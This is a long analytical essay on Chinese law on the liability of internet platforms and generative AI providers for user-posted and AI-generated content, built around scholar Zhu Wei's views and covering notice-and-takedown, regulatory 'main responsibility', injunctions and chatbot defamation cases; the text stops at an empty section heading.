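# Zhu Wei on the liability of internet platforms and AI services in China

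## Zhu Wei and the Chinese rules on platform liability

Zhu Wei (朱巍) is a Chinese legal scholar who specializes in internet and media law. He teaches at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, and newspapers regularly ask him what internet companies owe people harmed by online content. He was an associate professor in 2019, according to China Daily's *Clearer copyright rules urged*, and a professor as of July 2026, according to the Global Times report *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan* (Du, 2026). Chinese-language reports often also identify him as deputy director of the university's Communication Law Research Center.

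Zhu works between law and media studies, and reporters describe him in different ways. Li (2020), in *Chinese social media provides platforms for freedom of expression*, called him a communication researcher and an expert on cyberspace security. The Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and China Daily is also state-owned. Articles like these give him a few sentences on a new law or a current dispute, which leaves little room to explain the conditions that decide whether a platform is liable.

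Those conditions come from two separate sets of rules. Someone harmed by a post can sue the platform for damages under the Civil Code, the general statute of private law in force since January 1, 2021. Regulators can also punish the platform for managing its service badly, under a duty that Chinese officials call "main responsibility" (主体责任, also translated as "primary responsibility"). Both sets of rules apply to platforms that carry users' posts, and China has since added special rules for companies whose own AI generates the content.

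### Civil liability

Under Article 1194 of the Civil Code, users and platforms that infringe other people's civil rights online are liable for it. A platform is liable for something a user posted only if it was at fault, meaning that it failed to take the care the law required. Articles 1195 to 1197 set out when a platform is at fault.

The process usually begins with a notice. Under Article 1195, the injured person may ask the platform to take "necessary measures", such as deleting the post, blocking it or disconnecting a link. The notice must contain preliminary evidence of the infringement and the sender's real identity. Until it receives a notice, the platform has no general duty to look for infringements. Asia IP's *Rules for determining civil liability of online platforms for IP infringement*, a guide to the case law on intellectual property, states that platforms need not review content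 in advance.

There is some dispute over how much evidence counts as "preliminary". In *论“通知—移除”规则中网络服务平台的法律责任*, an article on the parallel rule for online shops, 马 and 谢 (2019), two lawyers at Fudan University, set the standard below that of a civil trial because the procedure is meant to stop some infringements quickly and cheaply. They did not want it much lower, since a low standard invites false complaints.

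Once a platform receives a proper notice, it must promptly forward the notice to the user who posted the material and take necessary measures that suit the evidence and the type of service it runs. Article 36 of the 2009 Tort Liability Law, which the Civil Code replaced, did not require platforms to forward the notice and did not mention the type of service.

"Necessary measures" need not mean deletion. 马 and 谢 point out that the statutory list ends in "etc." (等) and cite a 2015 patent case about the shopping site Tmall. The High Court of Zhejiang province held that Tmall did not have to remove a product as soon as someone complained about it, but did have to forward the complaint to the seller and ask for a reply, because complaining would otherwise be pointless. The Supreme People's Court later made the decision a guiding case. It is doubtful that forwarding alone would still be enough.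 The two lawyers note that when a statute lists forwarding alongside necessary measures, as the E-Commerce Law does, a court can hardly treat forwarding as one of those measures. Article 1195 also lists them side by side.

The type of service matters because some companies cannot remove the offending item. In February 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim against Tencent over an infringing "mini-program", a small app that runs inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging service. Tencent did not store the app's content and could not delete individual items from it.

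All this rests on the duty of care, meaning the precautions the law expects of a company given what it can foresee and control. 马 and 谢 want courts to set it case by case, looking at the kind of right involved, the completeness of the notice and the platform's resources. Their most useful idea is that the duty depends on how difficult the question is. A platform should get the answer right if anyone could see it by comparing two pictures. If the answer depends on technical facts the platform does not have, it should examine the complaint seriously, and is not at fault if it still reaches the wrong result. They wrote about patents and trademarks, but the reasoning seems to fit defamation at least as well, since a platform can read an accusation and still be unable to find out whether it is true.

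A platform that receives a proper notice and fails to take necessary measures in time becomes jointly liable with the user for the harm that occurs after the platform should have acted. The injured person can collect full compensation for that harm from either of them.

Article 1196 lets the user reply with a counter-notice, a declaration that the post infringes nobody's rights, again with preliminary evidence and a real identity. The platform forwards it to the complainant and explains that the complainant can go to the authorities or to court. If the platform isn't notified of a complaint or lawsuit within a reasonable period, it must lift the measures. CGTN's *China's Civil Code* (2020), a report by the state broadcaster's international channel, quotes Long Jun, a law professor at Tsinghua University, as objecting that under the older law platforms had begun to take the place of judges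 in disputes that even courts find hard. The counter-notice partly answers this objection, because a contested case either goes to a court or an authority or ends with the post being restored.

False complaints are the other reason for the procedure, and Article 1195 makes the sender of a mistaken notice liable for the harm it causes. 马 and 谢 report Alibaba's figures for 2018, according to which malicious notices affected 1.03 million merchants and 6 million product links, at a cost of 107 million yuan. In one case, a complainant used a false identity document and a forged trademark certificate to get a competitor's goods removed.

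A platform can also be liable without receiving notice. Under Article 1197, a platform that knew or should have known of the infringement and took no necessary measures is jointly liable with the user, and the article does not limit this liability to the further harm. Most of the argument is over whether the platform should have known. The Supreme People's Court has given judges a list of factors for cases about reputation, privacy and similar rights. They include whether the platform recommended, ranked or edited the item (by hand or automatically), how obvious the infringement was, how many people viewed it, and whether the platform had dealt with earlier infringements by the same user. A platform is therefore more likely to be liable for a post it pushed to the top of its trending list than for an identical post that sat unseen on a personal page.

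Lawyers use the term "safe harbor" for the protection given to a platform that did not know about unlawful material and acted once notified. The term comes from American copyright law and fits the Chinese rules only loosely. The American statute gives immunity to a platform that meets its conditions, including immunity from claims by users whose material it removed by mistake. The Chinese statutes that 马 and 谢 compared with it make a platform liable for failing to act but do not address mistaken removal. In their view, the ordinary fault rule applies to such removals, so a platform that carelessly deletes lawful material may owe the user compensation.

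### Main responsibility

In *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, Wang traces the administrative duty to a 2000 regulation that required internet services to monitor for illegal content and stop its distribution when they found it. In about 2014, officials began to stress that platforms must take "main responsibility" for content. Xi Jinping used the phrase in a 2016 speech, and according to Wang, every relevant regulation since 2017 has contained it.

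The central text is a set of rules on the "ecology" of online content, issued in December 2019 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. The rules took effect in March 2020. Article 8 states the main responsibility in general terms, and Article 9 sets out what it requires in practice. The platform must have procedures for registering users, reviewing posts and comments, patrolling the service in real time and dealing with rumors, and it must put a named person in charge. Article 10 forbids the platform to spread the content that Article 6 bans, which includes insult, defamation, threats to national security and rumors that disturb public order. When the platform discovers such content, it must act at once, keep a record and report to the authorities.

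In September 2021 the CAC followed with opinions on how to tighten the duty. They cover a platform's operations, from community rules and account management to content review, recommendation, the protection of minors and staffing. Such opinions are policy guidance and carry no penalties of their own, but companies can learn from them what inspectors will look for.

The CAC and its local offices are mainly responsible for enforcement. Other ministries sometimes intervene. In 2018 the broadcasting regulator made ByteDance, the owner of the video app Douyin, permanently close a popular joke app over vulgar content. If a platform fails to follow required procedures, officials can summon its managers, issue a warning and set a deadline. If it lets banned content through, the 2020 rules defer to other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law. Under the version in force since January 1, 2026, fines start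 at 50,000 yuan, rise to 2 million in serious cases and reach 10 million when the consequences are especially grave. The authorities can also suspend the business, shut the site or app, or revoke its license.

Some scholars have classified the Chinese system as "strict liability", meaning liability without fault. Wang finds the label misleading because it describes at most a platform's liability to the regulator, and only for some banned material, such as politically sensitive content. Toward injured individuals, Chinese platforms have the same conditional liability as platforms in the European Union. This seems right, and the 2020 rules further qualify the label, since Article 10 makes the duty to remove material depend on discovering it. But a company that must patrol its service in real time gains little by saying it saw nothing, since that may amount to admitting that its patrols failed.

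The duty is still growing. *《中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见* (新京报, 2026) reported that the CAC published a draft law against online abuse on July 29, 2026 and took comments until August 28. According to *反网络暴力法征求意见，要求平台建立网暴监测识别机制* (安, 2026), existing rules on abuse do not define main responsibility clearly enough, and the draft devotes a chapter to platforms. Platforms would have to run systems that detect abuse and to give victims a quick way to save evidence. The largest would also have to assess their risks and publish yearly reports. The top fine would again be 10 million yuan. At a meeting on the planned law in late 2024, lawyers from Douyin objected that nobody has a precise test for telling abuse from legitimate criticism.

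State media also press for earlier action. 央广网's *人民锐评：遏制网络谣言，平台不能只做“事后清道夫”* (2026), a commentary on the national radio broadcaster's website, responds to a fabricated screenshot in which food workers boasted of spitting into pastries. It accuses platforms of using the safe harbor to avoid responsibility and calls on them to pause recommendation of a sensitive post when it spreads abnormally fast. But it rejects reviewing every post before publication as technically unrealistic and close to excessive censorship.

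### One defamatory post under both sets of rules

Suppose a user of a video platform falsely claims on Monday that a dentist named Chen practices with a forged license. Three thousand people see the post by Thursday, when Chen sends the platform a notice with a copy of the license and proof of identity. Another 400,000 see it by Sunday.

Before Thursday, the platform has no duty under the Civil Code to act on this post unless it knows or should know that the accusation is false and harmful. Putting the video on a trending list would count against the platform. Its administrative duty already applies because defamation is banned content. The platform must have working review and patrols, and if its staff recognize the post as defamatory, they must deal with it without waiting for Chen. A filter would probably miss an accusation like this one, which looks the same whether it is true or false.

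Once the platform receives the notice, civil law requires it to forward the notice to the user and act on the evidence. Anyone can check the license in a public register, so the obvious measure is to block or delete the post. If the user replies with evidence of their own, the platform passes the reply to Chen and restores the post if Chen takes no further action. The notice also means the platform can no longer tell the regulator that it had not discovered the post. It must handle the complaint, keep a record and report banned content, and it may have to warn the user or suspend the account.

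The two sets of rules create opposing incentives here. The Civil Code requires the platform to restore a disputed post when the complainant drops the matter, but under the 2020 rules the platform can be punished if the post turns out to be defamatory. A cautious company will tend to leave the post down. 马 and 谢 noticed the same tendency among shopping sites, for which removal was the simplest, cheapest and safest option.

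If the platform does nothing, Chen can sue it together with the user for the harm done after it should have acted, including harm from most of the 400,000 later views. The user alone is liable for the damage from the first 3,000 views, unless Chen can show that the platform knew or should have known earlier. Chen can also ask a court for a personality-rights injunction under Article 997 of the Code, an order to stop an ongoing or imminent violation of rights such as reputation. The regulator can fine the platform for leaving banned content online without a lawsuit or proof of Chen's losses, but the money goes to the state. Paying the fine does not release the platform from paying damages, and if it cannot afford both, Chen's claim comes first under Article 187 of the Code.

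## What Zhu Wei asks of platforms: complaints, main responsibility and rumors

Zhu's fullest account of platforms' duties to the public is about search engines. On June 25, 2016, the CAC published 13 articles of rules for search services, and Zhu went through them in a column published that year on the news site Zhejiang Online (浙江在线). His later remarks are short press quotations about short-video apps in 2019, rumors in 2020 and court orders in 2023. Each concerns a different service or kind of harm, so reading them as one theory is risky.

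### When a platform has "discovered" something

Zhu called main responsibility the core of a search company's duties. To meet it, he wrote, the company has to review information, patrol public content, respond to emergencies, protect personal data, maintain secure safeguards and give the authorities technical support. He welcomed the duty to take complaints because it let the public supervise search companies too. He also wrote that the law is only the lowest level of morality and that an industry's own standards should be higher. The column does not discuss identity checks on ordinary users or penalties on their accounts.

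Under Article 8 of the search rules, a company that "discovers" that search results "obviously" contain unlawful information must stop showing them, keep a record and report to the authorities. Zhu read "discovers" broadly, to cover learning of unlawful material through the company's own monitoring (by software, staff or big data), a report from the public, or a notice from the person whose rights are at stake.

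If that is right, a search company that only waits for complaints neglects part of its duty to the regulator, even if nobody could win damages from it. Zhu did not say when waiting is enough, or address the important question of whether a company has "discovered" a page that its monitoring should have caught but missed.

Yin Peipei (尹培培), a law lecturer at Nanjing Normal University, discussed the same word in *网络安全行政处罚的归责原则* (2018), an article on penalties under the Cybersecurity Law. That law also requires a company to act when it discovers unlawful information. Yin concludes that regulators may punish a company only if it was at fault, and not if it failed to find the information or could not have found it. In practice, Yin writes, officials ignore fault when deciding penalties. They are used to enforcement campaigns aimed at a particular problem, and the penalties become arbitrary. Yin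 wants them to weigh both the company's state of mind and the objective facts, and to apply different standards to different kinds of information.

Zhu's column is closer to Yin's position than his focus on main responsibility would suggest, since he kept both conditions, "discovers" and "obviously". But his broad reading lets a regulator argue that a company with modern monitoring tools must have discovered whatever was there. He wrote the column before China adopted the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and he does not appear to have replied to Yin since.

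Criminal law requires a greater degree of fault. In June 2023 the Supreme People's Court, the top prosecutors' office and the police ministry issued draft guidance on online abuse. 新民周刊 (Xinmin Weekly), a Shanghai news magazine, reported that the draft would allow prosecution of a platform that left up abuse it had discovered in order to attract traffic. The platform must also have refused a regulator's order to correct the problem, and the consequences must be serious, such as the mass spread of unlawful information.

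### Paid and recommended content

Zhu asked more of search companies when they sold places in their results. In May 2016 the CAC and other agencies finished investigating Baidu, China's largest search engine, after the death of Wei Zexi, a student with cancer who had paid for an ineffective treatment at a hospital he found through Baidu. Zhu wanted search companies to check the accuracy of medical, drug and food information to prevent similar cases.

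He drew four duties for paid results from Article 11 of the rules, and all four apply before anyone complains. A search company must check its customers' qualifications, limit the share of a page that paid results take up, separate them visibly from ordinary results, and label each one. He also wanted every search company to follow the investigators' conclusions on Baidu by overhauling promotions that affect life and health and no longer ranking customers by payment alone. Search companies would also have to compensate injured users without making them wait for the advertiser to pay.

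The rules did not classify paid search results as advertising, and Zhu pointed out that a regulation of this rank could not reinterpret the Advertising Law. He left the question to the rules on internet advertising that were then in draft. Those rules, issued in July 2016, treated paid search results for goods and services as advertising.

By 2019 he was arguing that recommending content also raises a platform's duty. Short-video apps such as Douyin and Kuaishou classify what users upload and suggest videos to match each viewer's tastes. Zhu told China Daily that this means they "have the ability to differentiate content on their platforms". Operators had often complained that reviewing uploads was too hard, but he thought the new recommendation function had removed that excuse. He added that some apps already used big data and AI to help with review, which made obvious copies easier to find.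 He called it "urgent and necessary" to order the apps to review content strictly.

That interview was about copyright, where the argument works best, because an app can compare a new upload with a file that a rights holder has supplied. But recommending a video is a different task. The system has to predict who will watch it, and can do that very well without information about who owns it. The argument is weaker still for defamation, because sorting clips by subject and audience does not show whether an accusation is true. Zhu did not extend the argument to defamation in the interview.

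The public-law duty to review content also creates a problem of incentives, which Yao Zhiwei (姚志伟) of Guangdong University of Finance analyzes in *公法阴影下的避风港*. Yao describes several ways the duty weakens the safe harbor. Sometimes it passes directly into private law. A court may also treat a breach of the public duty as proof that the platform was careless and therefore liable. Oddly, a platform that does carry out its public duty may face a higher duty of care in private law as a result. Zhu's 2019 argument has this effect because he cited the apps' existing review tools as a reason to demand more review, which might lead a company to build worse tools.

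Yao proposes a "firewall" between the two duties and an exemption from liability for platforms that have done the review the public rules require. Zhu saw the connection between public and private law as an advantage. He described the search rules as a link between the two, and read their provision for compensation "according to law" as a reference to tort law, including damages for mental distress and remedies such as an apology or disconnecting a link. On his reading, then, the rules did not give users a new no-fault claim. He did not discuss whether breaching the rules could itself be evidence of fault, which is Yao's concern.

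### Over-deletion

Strict review can harm users whose posts are lawful. Kong Xiangwen (孔祥稳), a lecturer at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, describes this problem in *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思*. Officials lack the technology and staff to police online content, so they require platforms to do it. But the statutes are vague about what is unlawful and how much platforms must check. Kong warns that platforms may infringe users' rights as a result, and that ever tighter regulation may lead people to keep lawful opinions to themselves. Users have little protection because moderation looks like a private matter between a company and its customer, so the limits on officials don't apply. Kong wants lawmakers to better define the duty to review and to require platforms to protect users' basic rights.

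Zhu recognized that removing content can be wrongful. He wrote in 2016 that the fairness of search results affects the public's right to know and the freedom of expression of the people whose pages the search engine collects. He was especially hostile to paid deletion, in which a company or its employees make unfavorable pages disappear for money. He noted that a 2013 judicial interpretation had made this kind of business a crime and a 2014 one had made contracts for it void. He distinguished it from the ordinary steps an injured person might take, such as sending a notice, asking for a link to be cut or preserving evidence. The law protects those steps, and a successful claimant can recover normal lawyers' fees.

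This doesn't answer Kong, because a platform can delete a lawful post out of caution without taking a bribe or breaking any of the rules Zhu praised. Zhu does not seem to have replied to Kong.

Zhu did once name a limit on what platforms can do. In January 2020 he told Li that strict control of so much data was technically impossible, as users posted more than 10 million short videos a day on Kuaishou alone. Five months earlier he had wanted short-video apps to review content strictly. He may have changed his mind, but in 2019 he was talking about plagiarized videos, while in 2020 he was defending China against foreign media that accused it of controlling the internet too strictly. The two statements are compatible if strict review means catching obvious copies and strict control means supervising everything people say, though Zhu did not draw that distinction himself.

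### Rumors

In the same 2020 interview, after mentioning China's laws on personal information, online fraud and child pornography, Zhu said that rumors threatening national security and social stability should be controlled. This fits Wang's account of Chinese platform regulation, in which the overall goal is to manage public opinion. The remark does not cover most of the rumors that bring individuals to court, because a false story about a private person would seldom threaten national security.

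Zhu did not tell Li how to distinguish deliberate lies from careless reposts and honest mistakes, or how to divide the blame among author, reposter and platform. A fuller statement of his views on rumors is hard to find.

The law he has cited or welcomed does separate some of these cases. The 2013 interpretation that he used against paid deletion is mainly about online defamation. It covers people who invent a damaging claim and, in bad enough cases, people who knowingly spread an invented one. Prosecution becomes possible once a false post reaches 5,000 views or 500 reposts. The draft guidance of June 2023 is similar. According to 新民周刊, someone who accuses another person of a crime or misconduct online commits defamation only if they made the facts up or knew that somebody else had. One-sided or heated criticism is not criminal insult unless it amounts to wanton abuse or malicious vilification.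 Careless reposters therefore escape criminal liability, though they may still owe damages.

Zeng Chi, a researcher at Renmin University, told the magazine that many people online want a good story rather than the truth, so they don't pass corrections on. Zeng wants platforms to send a correction to every user who viewed the rumor, and to keep rumors off the trending list. The first proposal suits the apps that Zhu described in 2019, which already choose videos for each viewer. It also avoids some of the harm that Kong fears, because a correction can reach readers without anyone deleting a post. The July 2026 draft law against online abuse goes some way in this direction. According to *《中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见* (2026), a summary by the technology news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), platforms would need a system for refuting rumors and better channels for appeals against action on accounts.

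### The "sleeping" Article 997

Under the draft guidance of summer 2023, judges could use the personality-rights injunction in cases of online abuse. In July, Zhu told 新民周刊 that he thought Article 997 was "especially good" but that it had proved very difficult to use in practice. He said courts were refusing injunctions to victims who asked for them. He hoped the guidance would bring the "sleeping" article into use, so that people could defend their rights at the lowest possible cost.

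He did not explain why courts refuse, but the conditions for an injunction are probably part of the reason. In the same article, the lawyer Zheng Jingjing compared the injunction to the protective orders that courts make before a lawsuit, since it requires the abuser to delete the posts and stop the abuse before the court has tried the case. The harm must be urgent, serious and impossible to repair. A judge has to decide this on little evidence, and a mistake may silence someone who was telling the truth.

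The magazine was less hopeful than Zhu about injunctions. It said they take a long time and a victim may do better to report the post to the platform. On this view, an injunction is worth seeking when the platform or the people involved dispute what the post is and won't take it down. This limits the use of injunctions, but a platform is also worst placed to judge these disputed cases. A court order would spare it from guessing whether an accusation is true, and should reduce its temptation to delete every post that draws a complaint.

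Reporting to the platform often fails too. Strangers abused Zheng Linghua, a young woman, online over her pink hair. She asked them to remove their comments and then complained to the platform, but neither worked. She has since died. In another case, the wife of an internet celebrity got a platform to delete videos that used her likeness, but new accounts posted more. An injunction against one named user would not have stopped those accounts.

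The final guidance appeared in September 2023 and kept the provision on injunctions. Three years later the Supreme People's Court published a case in which a court had granted one, as Legal Daily reported in *最高法发布人民法院网络法治典型案例* (2026). From July 2023 a video blogger named Zhang publicly insulted and defamed another blogger, Li, accusing Li of coming between Zhang and a boyfriend. Zhang and a third blogger, Hu, whose accounts had more than 20 million followers combined, stirred up the topic together. The Supreme People's Court chose the case to clarify what judges should consider when someone applies for an injunction.

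So courts have now made some use of the article. But one model case is not enough to tell how often they still refuse, and the fact that judges needed such guidance in 2026 gives Zhu's complaint some support. The 2026 draft law would make applying easier, since victims could go to a basic-level court where they live. But the text of the draft that 新京报 published defines online abuse as a concentrated or sustained attack, so someone harmed by a single false post would probably still have to rely on Article 997 alone.

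## When the company's own AI generates the content

It is hard to find a dated statement by Zhu on the legal duties of AI providers, meaning companies that offer the public a service generating text, images, audio or video. This applies to China's 2023 rules on generative AI, false chatbot answers, training data, companion bots, AI agents and the guidance on AI cases that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026. His arguments about platforms concern material that somebody else made. But when an AI provider's chatbot falsely says that someone has a criminal record, there may be no other author to sue and no post to delete.

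An AI provider's liability depends largely on how the law classifies it. A content producer is responsible for its content from the start, even if no one has complained. A host has only the conditional liability of a platform that carries users' posts. If the chatbot is a product, its maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was careful. Chinese regulators classified providers as content producers in 2023, but the courts have since come close to treating them as hosts.

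### A producer's responsibility

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on July 10, 2023, and the measures took effect on August 15. Chen Xiaoxia (陈晓霞, 2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》的五大要点解读*, took the gap of only three months between the public draft and the final text as a sign of official concern about the speed of the technology. Article 9 makes a provider responsible as a producer of online content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The draft had allowed three months to retrain a model so that it would not generate the same content again, but the final text has no such deadline.

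Article 14 depends on the word "discovers", which Zhu read broadly in the 2016 search rules to include what a company learns from its own monitoring. Applied to a chatbot, that reading would cover much of its output, because every answer passes through the provider's servers and software can scan it before the user sees it. A scan can catch pornography or a banned slogan, but it would usually miss a plausible but false claim that someone was convicted of a crime.

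The measures are administrative rules and do not settle when an injured person can claim damages. Xiong Qi (熊琦, 2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, complains that the regulatory documents fail to separate supplying content from supplying a service, which leaves courts unsure which liability rules apply. Yang Xianbin (杨显滨, 2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, accepts the mixture, treating the provider as both a producer of content and the manager of a platform, with a duty to review. A provider that neglects this duty would normally bear only supplementary liability, after the direct wrongdoer, but would be jointly liable if it knew or should have known of the infringement. Supplementary liability works when a user caused the falsehood, but if the model made it up, there is no direct wrongdoer to be liable before the provider.

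### Two false answers in court

The Hangzhou Internet Court decided a case, made public in January 2026, about a chatbot's false answer. In June 2025 a user asked the chatbot about applying to a university, and the answer included a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the error and generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after the user pasted in the university's admissions information, then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

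The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the judges classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused harm. The user could not show harm, because the false answer had not changed any later decision. The promise did not bind the company, because an AI is not a legal person and the company had not authorized it to make promises. The judges added that developers have limited control over answers and that strict liability could hinder innovation.

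Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content and transparency but "pragmatic on accuracy". Providers have so far defended themselves successfully against claims when they could show that they had filters, takedown procedures, repeated warnings and safeguards such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before answering.

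The Hangzhou case is a poor guide to defamation. The user was the person misled, noticed the mistake and lost nothing. When a chatbot's answer falsely describes someone as a criminal, that person usually never sees the conversation and has no chance to correct it.

A judgment of the Guangzhou Internet Court comes closer. Hu Jianmin (胡剑敏), a court official, described it at a panel covered in 每日经济新闻's *从“AI偷脸”到“大模型虚假输出”，司法如何追赶技术狂奔的速度？* (2026). Someone had asked an AI whether a certain institution was "legitimate" (正规). The AI answered that it was not, and the institution sued. The court found that the user had steered the answer to some extent, because the question allowed only a yes or a no and "legitimate" has no precise meaning. It concluded that the provider could not bear all the responsibility. The judges also examined whether the provider's data sources were credible, whether its system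 met the current technical standard, and whether anyone had intervened manually in the output.

Giving weight to how the user asked the question is hard to accept in a defamation case. An employer who asks "Does this person have a criminal record?" is also asking a closed question, but in good faith, and the wrong answer comes from the provider's system. Telling the victim that the employer shares the blame does little to help. The case for weighing the user's input is stronger when the user dictates the falsehood, but even then that input can count against the provider. Wang Chongmin (王崇敏) and Gu Jiayuan (顾佳媛) (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, argue that providers should give risk warnings and promptly block content when an output barely alters what the user typed, because the risk of infringement is then high.

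### The opinions of September 2026

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance for lower courts, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Article 3 confirms that ordinary fault liability applies to AI unless a statute provides otherwise. In judging fault, courts should consider how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, and how far the harm could spread. They should also ask what the developer and provider did to prevent infringement, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the result.

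Under Article 7, judges should be cautious about holding providers liable. If content automatically generated by an AI violates someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights, the injured person can send the provider the same kind of notice as they would send a platform. The provider is liable if it then fails to take necessary measures promptly, such as no longer generating the content. A user who maliciously induces the output with prompts is liable too, and the necessary measures may then include blocking those prompts.

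Zhou Jiahai (周加海), head of the court's research office, explained in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) that providers cannot foresee everything users will type and generate far too much to review each output in advance. Once they receive a notice, they can and should act. Zhu was less willing to accept a similar excuse from short-video apps in 2019. Zhou's explanation is not entirely convincing, since the provider's software processes each prompt before the answer goes out, though checking whether the answer is true is harder.

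Li Jian (李剑), who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that liability should match a company's control and duty of care, but he was speaking about copyright, according to 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). In copyright cases, judges look at matters such as who supplied the training data, what each party contributed to the output and who profited. Some commentary applies the principle to the opinions more broadly, and 程 (2026), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, treats it as their central legal idea. Control also matters under Article 3, but a reputation claim will normally start with the notice.

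人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), a report in the court's own newspaper, says that members of the court's judicial committee, when discussing the draft, would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code to a provider that ignored an obvious risk. Article 1197 is an awkward fit because it concerns users who misuse a service, and no user has done so when the AI produces a falsehood on its own. The most likely defendant would be a provider whose own tests kept turning up invented convictions, or one that had already received complaints about the same person. The report also mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable over a criminal charge that its AI made up.

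### Stopping an answer that nobody posted

Suppose a chatbot states that Lin Hao, an accountant in Chengdu, went to prison for embezzlement in 2019. Lin has never committed a crime. A client sends Lin a screenshot, and Lin forwards it to the provider with proof of identity and a police certificate showing no criminal record.

A video platform would respond to an infringement notice by deleting the post, but deleting an AI conversation achieves very little because the next user gets a freshly generated answer. Xu Wei (徐伟, 2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, argues that the purpose of necessary measures therefore shifts from dealing with an infringement that has happened to preventing a repeat. Xu considers a screenshot or chat log enough to identify the content, and would let people other than the victim send the notice, although Article 7 mentions only notices from the victim.

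The surest measure would be to suppress every answer containing the name, but that would also remove everything true about the accountant and about the other people who are surely called Lin Hao. A filter that catches the name only next to an accusation of crime would block fewer legitimate answers but miss more false ones, such as an answer about "the accountant at that firm who went to prison". Blocking the prompt is no use if the prompt was "Who is Lin Hao?" If the chatbot searched the web and confused Lin with someone in an old court report, the company can correct the search. If the falsehood comes from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, the company may have to retrain the model, which costs more and may fail.

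Xiong would count changing the model's parameters as a necessary measure when a particular prompt reliably reproduces the infringing content. Xiong was writing about copyright, but the threshold would suit Lin's case too. A falsehood that recurs is probably something the model learned, while one that appears once in thousands of answers may be an accident that retraining would not reliably prevent.

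How reliable a measure has to be depends on how Article 7 is read. In an invented example, 5,000 people a year ask about Lin and 4% of the answers contain the accusation, so a narrow filter that catches 95% of these 200 false answers leaves 10. On a literal reading of Article 7, the provider has still not stopped generating the content. If Article 3 is taken into account, the provider is at fault only if it failed to do something it could reasonably have done. The second reading fits fault liability better, but it means the standard rises as the technology improves. A provider can have a second model check whether any source supports an accusation against a named person, and hold the answer back if none does. Once competitors do this routinely, a provider that doesn't will find it hard to excuse the remaining ten false answers a year.

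Xu would limit the duty to prevent repeats according to the business model and the state of the technology, and would have it expire after a time. A time limit is reasonable for a burdensome measure. It also avoids a permanent filter, which would hide a real conviction if Lin later committed a crime. It makes less sense for a filter that is easy to run while the model still generates the accusation. The provider should probably also test each new version of the model, since a correction to the old one may not carry over.

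A chatbot's spontaneous answer has no author to send a counter-notice, so nobody in this procedure argues for keeping it. A real embezzler might use a forged certificate to get a provider to suppress a true answer, since the provider has no reason to resist. Xu does not think the lack of a counter-notice is enough to reject the notice rule. That seems right for people like Lin, but the procedure still lacks one of the few checks on over-deletion.

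Xu and Xiong also disagree about why the notice rule covers AI. Xu argues that it applies directly because it is a ground of liability and not an exemption, while Xiong applies it by analogy. 人民法院报 reported that the drafters of the opinions also relied on analogy. Article 7 cites Article 1195 of the Civil Code only for content that a user maliciously induced. The difference between direct application and analogy could affect what Lin recovers. For spontaneous falsehoods, Article 7 refers to "the damage caused" but does not specify whether this excludes earlier damage. Article 1195 does exclude earlier damage, and the analogy suggests that Article 7 does too.

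Lin might have an easier case under the law on personal information. Zhu Xiaofeng (朱晓峰, 2026) argues in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* that courts should presume fault when the defendant is liable as a processor of personal information, so the company would have to prove it was careful. Article 3 allows this because it makes an exception for statutes that presume fault.

Even a successful claim may bring Lin little money. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), Xu argues that damages should be modest and should usually include nothing for emotional distress, since the provider was only careless and each conversation reaches few people. Xu would also exclude downstream harm from the false content. Reputation suffers only if readers believe the answer, and Xu thinks people who understand the technology shouldn't, but concedes that most users don't understand it. Users also trust chatbots more as the answers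 improve, and a single reader can do great harm if that reader is Lin's employer. Xu's more useful proposal is that the provider send a correction to the users who received the false answer, or publish it on a dedicated page. This resembles Zeng Chi's idea for rumors on social media, and a provider that keeps chat logs can easily find those users.

If Lin cannot wait for a trial, Lin could seek an injunction, which Article 8 of the opinions covers. 新华社's *法治护航 让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) reports that courts may order AI providers, as well as users and platforms, to take necessary measures. This gives judges a new use for Article 997, which Zhu wanted them to apply more often. In Lin's case, the provider is the only party worth restraining. The judge would still have to decide what to order. No company can be sure of obeying an order never to generate a particular sentence again, but a court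 could check whether the company had installed a particular filter and tested the chatbot afterward.

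## When a platform carries AI-generated content

AI-generated videos usually reach the public through a carrying platform, a service where users publish content made with someone else's AI tool. Reporters quote Zhu often, so he has probably discussed face-swaps, cloned voices, AI rumors and AI labels. But no dated statement of his has been found on what duties platforms, uploaders or toolmakers have in these cases, or on whether a label reduces anyone's liability. His older arguments about search advertising and recommended videos are relevant, though applying them to AI content is an inference he might reject.

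### How the labels work

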